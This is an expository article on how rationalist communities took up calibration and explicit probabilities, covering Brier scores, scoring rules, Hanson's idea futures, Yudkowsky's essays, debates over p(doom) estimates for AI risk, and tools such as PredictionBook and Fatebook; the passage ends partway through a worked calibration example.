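# Rationalist calibration culture and the origins of AI forecasting

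## What calibration is and who took it up

Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they turn out to be right. Weather forecasters and psychologists have studied it for decades. From the late 2000s, a group of bloggers and readers on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong also made it a personal discipline. They put percentages on their beliefs, kept score and bet against one another in public. Some of them later volunteered for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency paid for, wrote questions for the forecasting website Metaculus, or founded groups that forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) with dates and probabilities.

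It is harder to say whether each step in that sequence led to the next, because academic psychologists, intelligence officials and a few physicists also influenced how people now forecast AI. Several of the methods are also older than the blogs.

### Credence, calibration and discrimination

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, such as 70% that it will rain tomorrow. A single credence is hard to fault, since 70% is compatible with both rain and no rain, but a few hundred can be checked against how often the claims turn out to be true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, wrote in a short entry on the site, *Well-calibrated probabilities*, that a set of probabilities is well calibrated if the things given 70% happen around 70% of the time. He describes the goal as being no more and no less certain than one's information warrants.

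Most people miss that goal by a wide margin because they are overconfident. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the research for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*. He wrote that people without training might be right about only 70% of the statements they make with 90% confidence, and about 60% of those they make with 75% confidence. A few hours of answering factual questions and checking the answers seems to correct much of this overconfidence. Hubbard Decision Research, a firm that sells such training, has trained more than 1,000 people and reports that 80% of them reach perfect calibration on trivia. The firm has a commercial interest in that result, and the evidence that skill at trivia carries over to real forecasts is weaker.

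Checking calibration means sorting forecasts into bins by stated probability and comparing the probabilities in each bin with the share of forecasts that came true. Javier Prieto's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022) did this with 743 predictions that Open Philanthropy's staff had made about their own grants. In the lowest bin, where the stated probabilities averaged 6%, 12% of the predictions came true. In the highest bin, where they were above 90%, only slightly more than half came true. But the highest bin held eight predictions, and the people who wrote the predictions usually also judged whether they had come true.

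Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and a small set gives little evidence of it. Nobody can check the calibration of a single forecast of the year in which AI will match human abilities, since that event will happen at most once. Readers have to rely on the forecaster's track record on other questions instead.

A calibrated forecaster can also be useless. A forecaster in Seattle could look up how often past Fourths of July were hot and give that figure as the chance of a hot Fourth every year. Over many years the figure will match the frequency, but nobody will learn from it whether a particular Fourth will be hot. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses forecasts of this kind, which are calibrated by construction but often spread too widely to be informative, as a reference point. Prieto's example is a person who gives every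 randomly chosen stock a 50% chance of going up, and who will be well calibrated but make no money.

Both forecasters lack discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to events that will happen and low ones to events that will not. Forecasting researchers more often call this "resolution", but forecasters also use that word for the settling of a question, so "discrimination" is less ambiguous.

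### The Brier score

In 1950, the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that covers both qualities. It is the average squared difference, across all forecasts, between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose someone gives 80% to each of ten events, and eight of them happen. Each event that happens adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total, and each of the two that don't adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 0.32 + 1.28 = 1.60, so the average is 0.16. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

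It is tempting to conclude that the first person knows more about the events. That depends on where the 0.16 comes from. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, break the score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variability

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate, which is how often events happened across all the questions. Variability is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends only on the questions, so forecasters can't change it.

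If eight of ten events happen, variability is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is the entire score of a forecaster who gave the base rate of 80% every time. Suppose another forecaster says 80% for five events, four of which happen, and 20% for five others, one of which happens. This person was also 80% sure of ten things and right about eight, and the score is again 0.16. But because half the events happened, variability is 0.25, and the forecaster got a score below that by distinguishing the more likely events from the less likely ones.

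| Forecasts | Events that happened | Calibration error | Discrimination | Variability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all ten | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 80% on five, 20% on five | 4 and 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 50% on all ten | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Open Philanthropy's figures resemble the bottom row. Its staff's average score was 0.217, and about half of the events they predicted came true, so a constant 50% would have scored 0.25. Discrimination was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, which leaves a calibration error of only about 0.004. Prieto reports Muehlhauser's guess that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of what they know, but have to research a topic to discriminate well. The staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Muehlhauser says that little good research bears on this idea. If it is right, a community could teach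 calibration with little effort, but its members would still have to learn about AI to forecast it well.

The Brier score is an example of a proper scoring rule, which is a rule under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they actually believe. If any other answer has a strictly worse expected score, the rule is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea at least to Good in 1952. For the Brier score the proof takes a line. Someone who believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q* expects to score

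*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on the answer, and the squared term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they actually believe.

Other rules that look just as sensible can fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring. A person who believes 70% and says so then expects a penalty of 0.42, but would expect only 0.30 by saying 100%. People trying to minimize their penalty would therefore round their beliefs to 0% or 100%, and their forecasts would no longer show how confident they were.

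Published Brier scores use two scales. The Good Judgment Project, the research team behind the 2014 paper, added the squared gaps for both the event and its absence, which doubles every score for a yes-or-no question. On its scale, a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not, the worst possible score is 2, and the two people above who scored 0.16 and 0.25 would get 0.32 and 0.50. Prieto converts the 0.42 scored by the project's untrained first-year volunteers to 0.21, which is close to Open Philanthropy's 0.217. The similarity means little because, as Gneiting and Raftery warn, scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same questions. Predicting whether a government will fall is a different task from predicting whether a charity will hire two analysts.

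### Questions that can be settled

A forecast can be scored only if someone can say whether the event happened. Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding this, and operationalisation is the work of turning a vague question into one that can be settled by such rules. In its advice to users, Metaculus contrasts "When will the United States collapse?" with a question about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. Anyone can look up the score, but a country could arguably collapse in ways that a freedom index would miss. Operationalising a question usually loses part of its original meaning in this way. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* also require a question's title to match its resolution conditions, so that people who read only the title are not misled about what would count.

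Loose wording can make a forecast hard to judge, as a bet from 2016 shows. Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant, or as selling something regularly. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they needed an arbiter to refine the question and settle the dispute.

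AI is harder to define than meat. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for people who write technical forecasting questions, gives "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks) as its example of an ambiguous term. It also lists "trivial pathways" and "spurious resolutions", in which a question can resolve without the development its writer cared about. Whoever operationalises AGI therefore decides much of what is being forecast, and this influence is not visible in the forecasts themselves.

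### The groups and their dates

The rationalist community grew up around Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex, which he later replaced with Astral Codex Ten. Rationalists try to reason better using probability theory and research on cognitive biases. Many also worry that advanced AI could destroy humanity, a worry Yudkowsky did much to spread.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. It overlaps heavily with the rationalists and funds much of the work on risks from AI. Open Philanthropy is one of the movement's main funders. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, but by 2020 the figure had fallen to 8.2%.

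The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events. It competed with other university-based teams in four years of tournaments (*Developing expert political judgment*, 2016). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government body that funds research for the intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournaments. The project called its most accurate volunteers, about the top 2%, superforecasters.

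Two astrophysicists and a data scientist founded Metaculus, a website where users forecast for reputation instead of money. The site combines their forecasts into a single community prediction. In September 2022, Metaculus (2022) announced that it had become a public benefit corporation, a company with public aims in its charter. It also doubled its staff that year and set up an AI forecasting team.

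| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson begin writing on Overcoming Bias |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky launches LessWrong |
| 2011 | Effective altruism gets its name; the Good Judgment Project enters IARPA's tournament |
| 2013 | Alexander launches Slate Star Codex |
| 2015 | Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner publish *Superforecasting*; Metaculus opens |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy's staff consult Tetlock about forecasting |
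| 2021 | Alexander launches Astral Codex Ten |
| 2022 | Superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament |
| 2025 | A group of forecasters and writers publishes *AI 2027*, a dated scenario of AI progress |
| 2026 | Readers of Astral Codex Ten discuss forecasting questions for the year, one of them on US action on AI safety |

### People, habits and questions

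Rationalist calibration culture may have supplied AI forecasting with people, habits and questions. The blogs came before nearly everything else in the table, so the dates are consistent with this claim, but they don't prove it. Each part of the claim needs separate evidence.

For people, the evidence is the career paths of named forecasters who were active on the blogs before they forecast AI, preferably ones who credit the blogs with the move. Recruitment records are of limited help. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report that the Good Judgment Project found its volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. The "science blogs" could include rationalist blogs, but the category also covers many others.

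To show that a habit was borrowed, we need a documented case of copying, such as a scoring rule, training exercise or piece of software whose users say where they got it. Similarity is weak evidence, because the same methods were available in the academic literature. For example, Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* complains about overconfident pundits whom nobody holds to account. That complaint could have come from LessWrong or from Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts.

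Open Philanthropy's documented calibration methods came from psychologists and a consultant rather than from the rationalist blogs. In March 2016, Muehlhauser and two colleagues talked to Tetlock about calibration software and other ways to improve the organisation's forecasts, according to notes it published (Open Philanthropy, 2016). By October, Muehlhauser had also taken a calibration webinar from Hubbard's firm, which he describes as a short version of an exercise that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published in 1980. LessWrong and other blogs may have made him want the training, since he had earlier run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI risk organisation that Yudkowsky helped to found.

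For questions, the evidence is who wrote them, when, and whether their wording goes back to an earlier post or bet. The more unusual the wording, the stronger the evidence. Anyone curious about AI might ask when machines will match people, so finding that question in two places proves very little. If both places use the same odd threshold or unusual test, coincidence is a much less likely explanation.

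Shared membership between LessWrong and forecasting sites does not show that one led to the other. Someone who enjoys putting numbers on beliefs may join both for that reason, or may find the blog through the forecasting site. The volunteers in the Good Judgment Project were 83% male and 36 years old on average, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Respondents to a 2023 survey of LessWrong users were also mostly male and highly educated, and the majority were between 25 and 35. Two groups that attract such similar people will share members even if neither recruits from the other. A volunteer who did come from LessWrong could still have learned calibration habits at the tournament, where the project's training in probabilistic reasoning took about 45 minutes and improved accuracy over the following months.

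## Explicit probabilities on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

### Hanson's idea futures

Robin Hanson was urging people to bet on their beliefs sixteen years before he and Yudkowsky began writing on Overcoming Bias. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that universities reward academics for telling a good story rather than for being right. Peer reviewers risk nothing when they misjudge a paper, and a researcher whose unpopular theory turns out to be right gains little if they have already been denied tenure because of it. He proposed a market in bets on disputed scientific questions, which he called "idea futures". Newspapers would print the odds, the public would treat them as the expert consensus, and academics would have to back their claims with at least token bets. Someone would also keep statistics on how well each academic did.

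One of Hanson's examples is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died in 1930, decades before geologists took it seriously. In Hanson's alternative history, Wegener opens a market on whether a body of geologists will accept the theory in a century, and offers to stake one unit to win four. That bet makes money on average only if the theory has more than a 20% chance of being right. Colleagues who think the theory impossible can't just ignore or ridicule him, because unless they bet against him, the public estimate stays at 20%.

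Hanson also thought that markets could pay for research. In another of his stories, a foundation subsidises betting on the mass of the neutrino. A laboratory spends about $300,000 on an experiment and learns that a large mass is much less likely than the market's 4%. It bets against a large mass, publishes, and starts selling its bets when the price has dropped to 0.7%, gaining $400,000. At those prices the laboratory earns less than three cents on each dollar it stakes, so it would need to tie up about $15 million. Correcting a small probability in a market takes a lot of capital, which makes it harder to use markets to estimate unlikely catastrophes.

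The idea had precedents. Hanson quotes a challenge from about 1651 in which physicians excluded by the medical schools offered to divide several hundred poor patients by lot and bet 300 florins on whose half would have fewer funerals. In the Overcoming Bias post *Leamer's 1986 Idea Futures Proposal*, he credits the economist Edward Leamer with suggesting, four years before him, that journals publish odds on claims that later events could decide. Hanson had not known of Leamer's proposal, and in *Idea Futures* (1996) he dates his own idea to the autumn of 1988.

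Hanson (1992), in *Idea futures*, presented the idea to readers of *Extropy*, a magazine for transhumanists, who hope that technology will greatly extend human abilities. Versions in an academic journal and in *Wired* followed in 1995. After the bookmaker Ladbrokes and the magazine *New Scientist* offered odds on five scientific breakthroughs, a colleague declared Hanson "right on" in Marginal Revolution's *Gambling on Science* (2005), published before Overcoming Bias existed.

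Traders in a market like this only decide whether a bet is cheap, and the resulting price serves as the probability, so nobody has to state a credence. LessWrong's users later attached percentages to their own beliefs, often with no money at stake, and Hanson's proposal explains only part of that habit.

Some of them first met on mailing lists, where careful forecasting was not yet the practice. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, Wei Dai started a list in 1998 about the theory that all possible worlds are real, and the first messages on SL4, Yudkowsky's list about superintelligent AI and threats to humanity's survival, date from 2000. In 1999 Yudkowsky, who turned 20 that year, had written that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He gave no probability for either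 date.

### What Yudkowsky told his readers

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 with about twenty listed contributors, including Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, academic economists who studied prediction markets. Yudkowsky's essays there, and later on LessWrong, became the community's shared reading.

In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, from July 2007, Yudkowsky asks what it means to disagree about a fact. Two people argue over whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Both expect a recorder left beside the tree to pick up the same vibrations, so their dispute is about a word. By contrast, someone who drops a bowling ball from a building 120 metres high, and knows how fast things fall, can predict that it will hit the ground about five seconds later. Yudkowsky wants readers to ask of every belief what they should expect to see if it is true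 and, better still, what they should expect never to see, and to drop the belief if there is no answer.

This argument contains no percentages, and its requirement that a theory rule something out is familiar from the philosopher Karl Popper. But asking what one would observe is also the first step in making a forecasting question precise enough to resolve.

The mathematics came in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008), where Yudkowsky argues that nobody should be completely certain of anything. A probability *P* can also be written as odds, *P*/(1 − *P*), and the odds can be put on a logarithmic scale in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm:

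| Probability | Odds | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | about 10 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 40 |
| 99.999% | 99,999 to 1 | 50 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

On this scale, updating on evidence means adding or subtracting decibels. Suppose a claim starts at a probability of 0.0001, or −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false adds 20 decibels, which moves the claim to −20, a probability of about 1%. Probabilities of 99.99% and 99.999% look almost identical, but going from one to the other takes as much evidence as going from 50% to about 91%, and getting to 100% would take an infinite amount.

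Yudkowsky took the idea of measuring evidence in decibels from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Statisticians already had a similar warning against certainty, called Cromwell's rule. Yudkowsky gave a large lay audience a reason to ask how sure someone is when they say "I'm sure."

Yudkowsky also advised Overcoming Bias readers against stating explicit probabilities in some cases, though the community later became known for the practice. *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008) responds to a speaker at a conference on global catastrophes who opposed switching on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. The speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the physicists' safety analysis contained an error, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the machine would destroy the world if it did. Together, those figures imply a risk of at least one in a million.

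Yudkowsky accepted that the analysis might be wrong, but he objected to the figures because no calculation had produced them. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. The figures made a guess seem authoritative, and they implied that another physics paper could lower the risk, even though that paper might also be wrong. He conceded that putting a number on a gut feeling can expose contradictions between one's beliefs. But he said that a person who translates a feeling into "one in a thousand" should not expect such things to happen that often, which was why his own writing mostly used words like "maybe" and "probably".

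He admitted that his views were inconsistent. A lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would have alarmed him more than the collider did, yet he didn't believe he could make a million statements as safe as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He left the contradiction unresolved because changing one belief to fit another can make beliefs consistent without making them more accurate.

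Hanson disagreed in the comments. He said that most of his reasoning about social questions did not begin with numbers, so Yudkowsky's rule would stop him from using numbers almost anywhere. He advised people to make up a number and then revise it as soon as it conflicted with their other numbers. Another reader commented on the essay's one made-up probability, a 75% chance that the conference speakers would have used the same numbers whatever the physicists had published. The reader would have assumed Yudkowsky was more confident if he had not given the figure.

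In practice the community followed Hanson. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, later explained the reasoning in *The Bayesian Mindset* on Cold Takes, citing Yudkowsky for the intuition. Various theorems imply that people will make inconsistent choices unless they act as if they were weighing outcomes by probability and value. Karnofsky notes that the theorems don't require anyone to write the probabilities down. Writing them down is a bet that stated numbers improve human thinking, and only experience can show whether they do.

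### What LessWrong was for

Yudkowsky started LessWrong to get more people working on AI safety. According to the site's history page, he lost patience with people on SL4 who, in his view, could not think straight. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and failed. He then withdrew to do AI safety research himself, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills that such research needs. He planned to teach until the community could sustain itself, then return to research while continuing to find and train new researchers. In February 2009, his posts from Overcoming Bias became LessWrong's first material.

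This is the community's own account, written years later, but other details fit it. The *Timeline of the rationality community* mentions that when the site opened, it banned discussion of Yudkowsky's institute and its kind of AI research, which suggests that he wanted general reasoning taught first. The timeline also cites the institute's survey of nearly everyone who gave it more than $3,000 in 2013. Four of those donors had first heard of the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction dramatising the same lessons.

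That is why people who learned about calibration on LessWrong also heard a great deal about AI. But the plan called for researchers who could reason well about a hard technical problem, not for forecasters, and Yudkowsky has never encouraged people to forecast when advanced AI will arrive.

### The argument over credit

In June 2022, users of the Effective Altruism Forum argued over who had given them the habit of using probabilities. They were responding to Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a post critical of Yudkowsky's record of dramatic predictions. A commenter quoted a dialogue in which Yudkowsky defends his teenage self for giving dates without probabilities. He asks how the forerunners of effective altruism could have known to use probability distributions in 1999, when he hadn't told them to yet. Several readers found this arrogant, but one thought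 it was true and guessed that without Yudkowsky the community would have no culture of forecasting.

Another user replied that Hanson had published on betting markets in 1990, that Long Bets, a site for public wagers on the future, was running by 2003, and that Tetlock's book on the forecasts of political experts came out in 2005. This user argued that if Yudkowsky had never written anything, the ideas would have arrived anyway through people around Hanson, such as the economist Bryan Caplan, or through Jason Matheny, who later ran the intelligence tournament.

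The person defending Yudkowsky conceded that the dates counted against the claim that the culture would not exist without him. They maintained that he was probably still the individual most responsible for it, since few people in the community would otherwise have come across Hanson. A third user had found Yudkowsky through Hanson. The defender replied that the opposite route was much more common, though nobody had figures.

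One person said they owed their use of probabilities almost entirely to Tetlock and Caplan and not at all to Yudkowsky, and that even the election forecaster Nate Silver had influenced them more than Yudkowsky had. Garfinkel later wrote that he had learned about Bayes' theorem and the research on cognitive biases from college courses and popular books before he had any contact with rationalists or effective altruists.

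The dates show that Yudkowsky did not invent the practice, and that he wasn't following it in 1999, nine years after Hanson's paper. They are much weaker evidence about who learned from whom. For example, the argument cites Caplan's blogging in 2009 as an independent source of these ideas, but Caplan was already quoting Yudkowsky in March 2007, so readers who picked up the habit from Caplan may have got some of it indirectly from Yudkowsky. Two of the books that Garfinkel mentions, *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) and *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), show that a newcomer in the 2010s could learn these ideas without LessWrong, but they are little evidence about someone who joined in 2009.

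Both camps may be right about their own generation. The share of effective altruists who had found the movement through LessWrong fell sharply between 2014 and 2020, so early members would remember Yudkowsky as the source and later ones would not. Publication dates cannot show what would have happened without him.

### Probabilities for events without precedent

The habit is most controversial when people apply it to "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe for humanity. The term dates back at least to a 2010 LessWrong comment, whose writer suggested that an organisation asking for money to save the world was not the best source for an estimate.

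The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should give these estimates no weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they first consider how people justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to the accident records of similar drivers, but AI has no such record, and past animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution reveal little about whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine and lose control of it. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but they can estimate the risk from data on thousands of small impacts and a physical model that relates an asteroid's size to how often it strikes. No such model exists for technological progress and its regulation. Forecasters therefore rely on their own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results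 "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A good track record would not justify the numbers, they argue, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI and because scoring rules barely penalize overestimating the risk of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the other forecaster would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

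That number is so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, and luck in the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. Using only questions about rare events would require even fewer. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, none of which happens, appears to overestimate such risks, because if the forecasts were right there was a 95% chance that at least one event would happen. So a patient organiser could identify forecasters who exaggerate small risks in general. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds in one respect, because it would be unclear whether results on floods and coups had any bearing on AI.

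Scott Alexander had defended probabilities for one-off events earlier that year, in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues, in part, that percentages are clearer than words. If experts conclude that a Mars landing by 2050 is "unlikely", a space agency will want to know whether they mean 5% or 25%. He also argues that giving a percentage doesn't imply any particular amount of knowledge. Someone should assign heads a 50% chance whether they know a coin is fair or know only that it is biased in an unknown direction.

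He also argues that clients who act on a top forecasting team's estimate, such as a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, will do better over time than clients who act on a different figure, such as 38%. He cites research in which rounding superforecasters' figures lost information. He admits that people should be less sure of their numbers for AI, but he thinks they know enough to give one. They can start with a low figure because most technologies have not destroyed the world, then raise it because AI is more worrying than a trivial invention such as a new way of cracking walnuts. He says a person with no knowledge at all would have to answer 50%. This is doubtful, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. An equally ignorant person who counted "destroyed", "damaged" and "unharmed" as three outcomes would say 33%.

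Alexander's argument from results is strongest where forecasters have already answered many similar questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting in those cases. Their criticism doesn't undermine his argument from language, because they don't mind academics or companies using such numbers. They object when a government restricts what people may do, for instance by limiting the release of AI models, based on a number that nobody can justify to the people it burdens. One can therefore accept both his case for speaking in probabilities and their objection to such restrictions.

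Their critics replied that governments have to act under uncertainty anyway. Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unique events can be useful for policy. Aryeh Englander, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on the AI Snake Oil blog, noticed that they also expected restrictions on AI to be unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. He asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. He favoured policies that would be acceptable across a range of estimates. His point means that rejecting p(doom) estimates does not settle the policy question in favour of leaving AI alone, though it does not make the estimates any more reliable.

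Some of the sharpest criticism of p(doom) has come from inside the community. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) notes that some people use the term for the chance that AI ever kills everyone, while others include nuclear war and climate change. In August 2025 a LessWrong user who had assumed that Yudkowsky more or less coined the term was surprised to find him attacking it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* (2025) records that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading "AI timelines" at parties, and that they then started trading p(doom) instead. He complained that the figure leaves out what people will do about the danger, and that two people with the same number can picture quite different futures. He also objected that most people asked for their p(doom) have had no training in calibration and end up wearing the number like an astrological sign. He would rather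 ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

That question also drew objections. One user, who also disliked p(doom), wanted to know whose policy Yudkowsky meant, and another asked whether it had to cut the risk to 10% or to zero. Several users defended the numbers, and one thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. The host of *Doom Debates*, an interview show about AI risk, has made a more modest case for them. He reports that more than a third of his guests either dispute the question or give an answer outside the 10% to 90% range. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball debated on the show, one put the risk above 90% and the other below 0.1%, and the host thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy. Such rough numbers can distinguish an alarmed person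 from an unworried one, but they can't support finer distinctions.

People still state probabilities to fractions of a percent. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, breaks the argument for catastrophe into eleven claims, gets 42.22% from them, then lowers the figure to allow for other considerations. The final number is higher than the writer's previous one, mostly because the writer changed how they make that last adjustment. The writer estimates that the old method had understated the risk by more than a factor of ten.

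## PredictionBook and other tools for practising calibration

Tricycle Developments, the company that hosted LessWrong, built PredictionBook, a free website where people could record predictions and see how often they were right. The developers told readers that several of them were keen LessWrong users and that most of their non-profit work was connected with Yudkowsky's AI institute. Yudkowsky (2009) recommended the site to LessWrong that October in *Track your calibration*. LessWrong's readers had had access to it for well over a decade when he complained that people announce a p(doom) without any training in calibration.

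### A claim, a date and a percentage

PredictionBook users entered a claim, set a date for settling it and gave the probability that it would come true. Others could add their own probabilities and short comments. After the date, someone marked the claim right or wrong, and the site plotted each user's probabilities against how often those claims had come true. A page on LessWrong lists more than 8,000 claims from the site's early years.

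The site had no strict resolution criteria, and anyone could judge any claim, even one they had not forecast. This made it quick to use but easy to misuse. Some early users typed a percentage and then pressed "right" to confirm it, which marked a future event as having already happened.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who became PredictionBook's heaviest user, found that writing a good claim was often harder than assigning it a probability. In the section of *Prediction Markets* called "1001 PredictionBook Nights", he reports that most of his beliefs could not be tested. Pundits' beliefs were no easier to test. For example, before a ratings agency downgraded US government debt in 2011, commentators made furious predictions about a downgrade without specifying whether they meant by one agency, most of them or all of them.

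A precise claim can also expose a mistake before the deadline. Gwern once gave a 3% probability to the claim that someone would have a confirmed age of 130 by 2025. He then worked out that this person would already have to be 116 in 2011, when the oldest person alive was 115.

### Praise and use

Yudkowsky expected users to struggle to think of short-term predictions worth tracking and to keep going when the results were discouraging, "as they probably will be". He hoped that rationalists would challenge each other to put numbers on the record. The developers promised to put more work into the site if traffic grew.

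When Gwern asked for new features on PredictionBook, a developer showed him the traffic figures. He repeated them in a comment, probably from late 2011 or 2012, on the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Get paid to train your rationality*. LessWrong had about 140,000 unique visitors in 30 days. Four people, including Gwern, visited PredictionBook more than ten times in that period.

People still recommended PredictionBook. Scott Alexander, disappointed by his readers' calibration in LessWrong's 2012 survey, suggested that they practise on it to improve. Clearer Thinking's *Want to know how often you're right* (2018) called it one of the group's favourite online tools. In August 2020 a blogger proposed using it in place of a weekly review of one's plans. By December, Elizabeth (2020) reported in *Follow Up* having given it up, because the site kept bringing up a task that Elizabeth had meant to finish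 and hadn't.

Rethink Priorities, a research group in the effective altruism movement, later collected 47,548 predictions from 1,846 users of the site. A third of those users had made only one prediction, while the 76 most active had made 68% of the total.

Very few of LessWrong's readers practised calibration on the site the community recommended for it. Some tracked their predictions elsewhere. Alexander published graded predictions on his blog every year, and Econlib (2017) praised his results for 2014 to 2016. A spreadsheet was used by Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, a group best known for surveying AI researchers about when machines will outperform people. Nobody has counted such private records, and the site's traffic is a poor guide to how many exist.

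### The successors

Later tools were designed to make practice less tedious. One way was to use trivia, because players can learn at once whether they were right. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, had a credence game in which players answered questions and said how sure they were. Open Philanthropy also offered a calibration app. Sage, a charity that Eli Lifland co-founded before he worked on *AI 2027*, runs a training site called Quantified Intuitions. Adam B, who develops Sage's tools, has added questions about how the world has changed in 200 years to its calibration app.

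Sage's other tool, Fatebook, is for real predictions. It dates from 2023 and fixes many of the problems PredictionBook's users had complained about. A user types a sentence such as "I will finish the draft by Friday", and the software picks out the date. Predictions are private unless the user shares them. When the date arrives, Fatebook emails the user to ask whether the answer was yes, no or ambiguous. Over time, the user builds up a Brier score and a calibration chart. Fatebook also works inside the office chat program Slack, so a team can forecast its deadlines without opening another website.

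The makers of these tools acknowledge what they borrowed, which meets the standard of evidence for a borrowed habit. Fatebook's developer calls it a successor to PredictionBook in many ways, and users can import their old PredictionBook records. The programmer of *Predict*, a phone app for logging personal predictions, copied its scoring from the credence game.

Nobody is developing PredictionBook any more. The code ended up with the technology team of Bellroy, an Australian company. According to Bellroy's *PredictionBook* page, the owner archived it on 10 January 2024, which made it read-only. Archiving the code doesn't take the website offline, but an unmaintained site is a bad place to store a forecast for 2040. Gwern had worried about this from the start. He copied hundreds of predictions into PredictionBook from other registries, one of which, WrongTomorrow, then disappeared without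 notice.

Fatebook may face the same problem. Its developer has said that other projects now take up most of his time. Users can export their forecasts, though.

### Two long records

Grace's spreadsheet is the best individual record. Over four years she collected a thousand predictions with known outcomes, mostly about daily life. For example, she gave an 88% chance to seeing a housemate before midnight and a 45% chance to being invited to play a particular game that day. She sorted 630 of the predictions, mostly about things other than her own behaviour, into eleven groups by probability. The average gap between the forecast probability and how often the events happened was just under 3 percentage points.

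The group around 40% contained 45 predictions. The exact probabilities that she gave them add up to 17.28, which is the number of events she was implicitly expecting, and 18 happened:

average forecast = 17.28 / 45 = 38.4%

frequency = 18 / 45 = 40.0%

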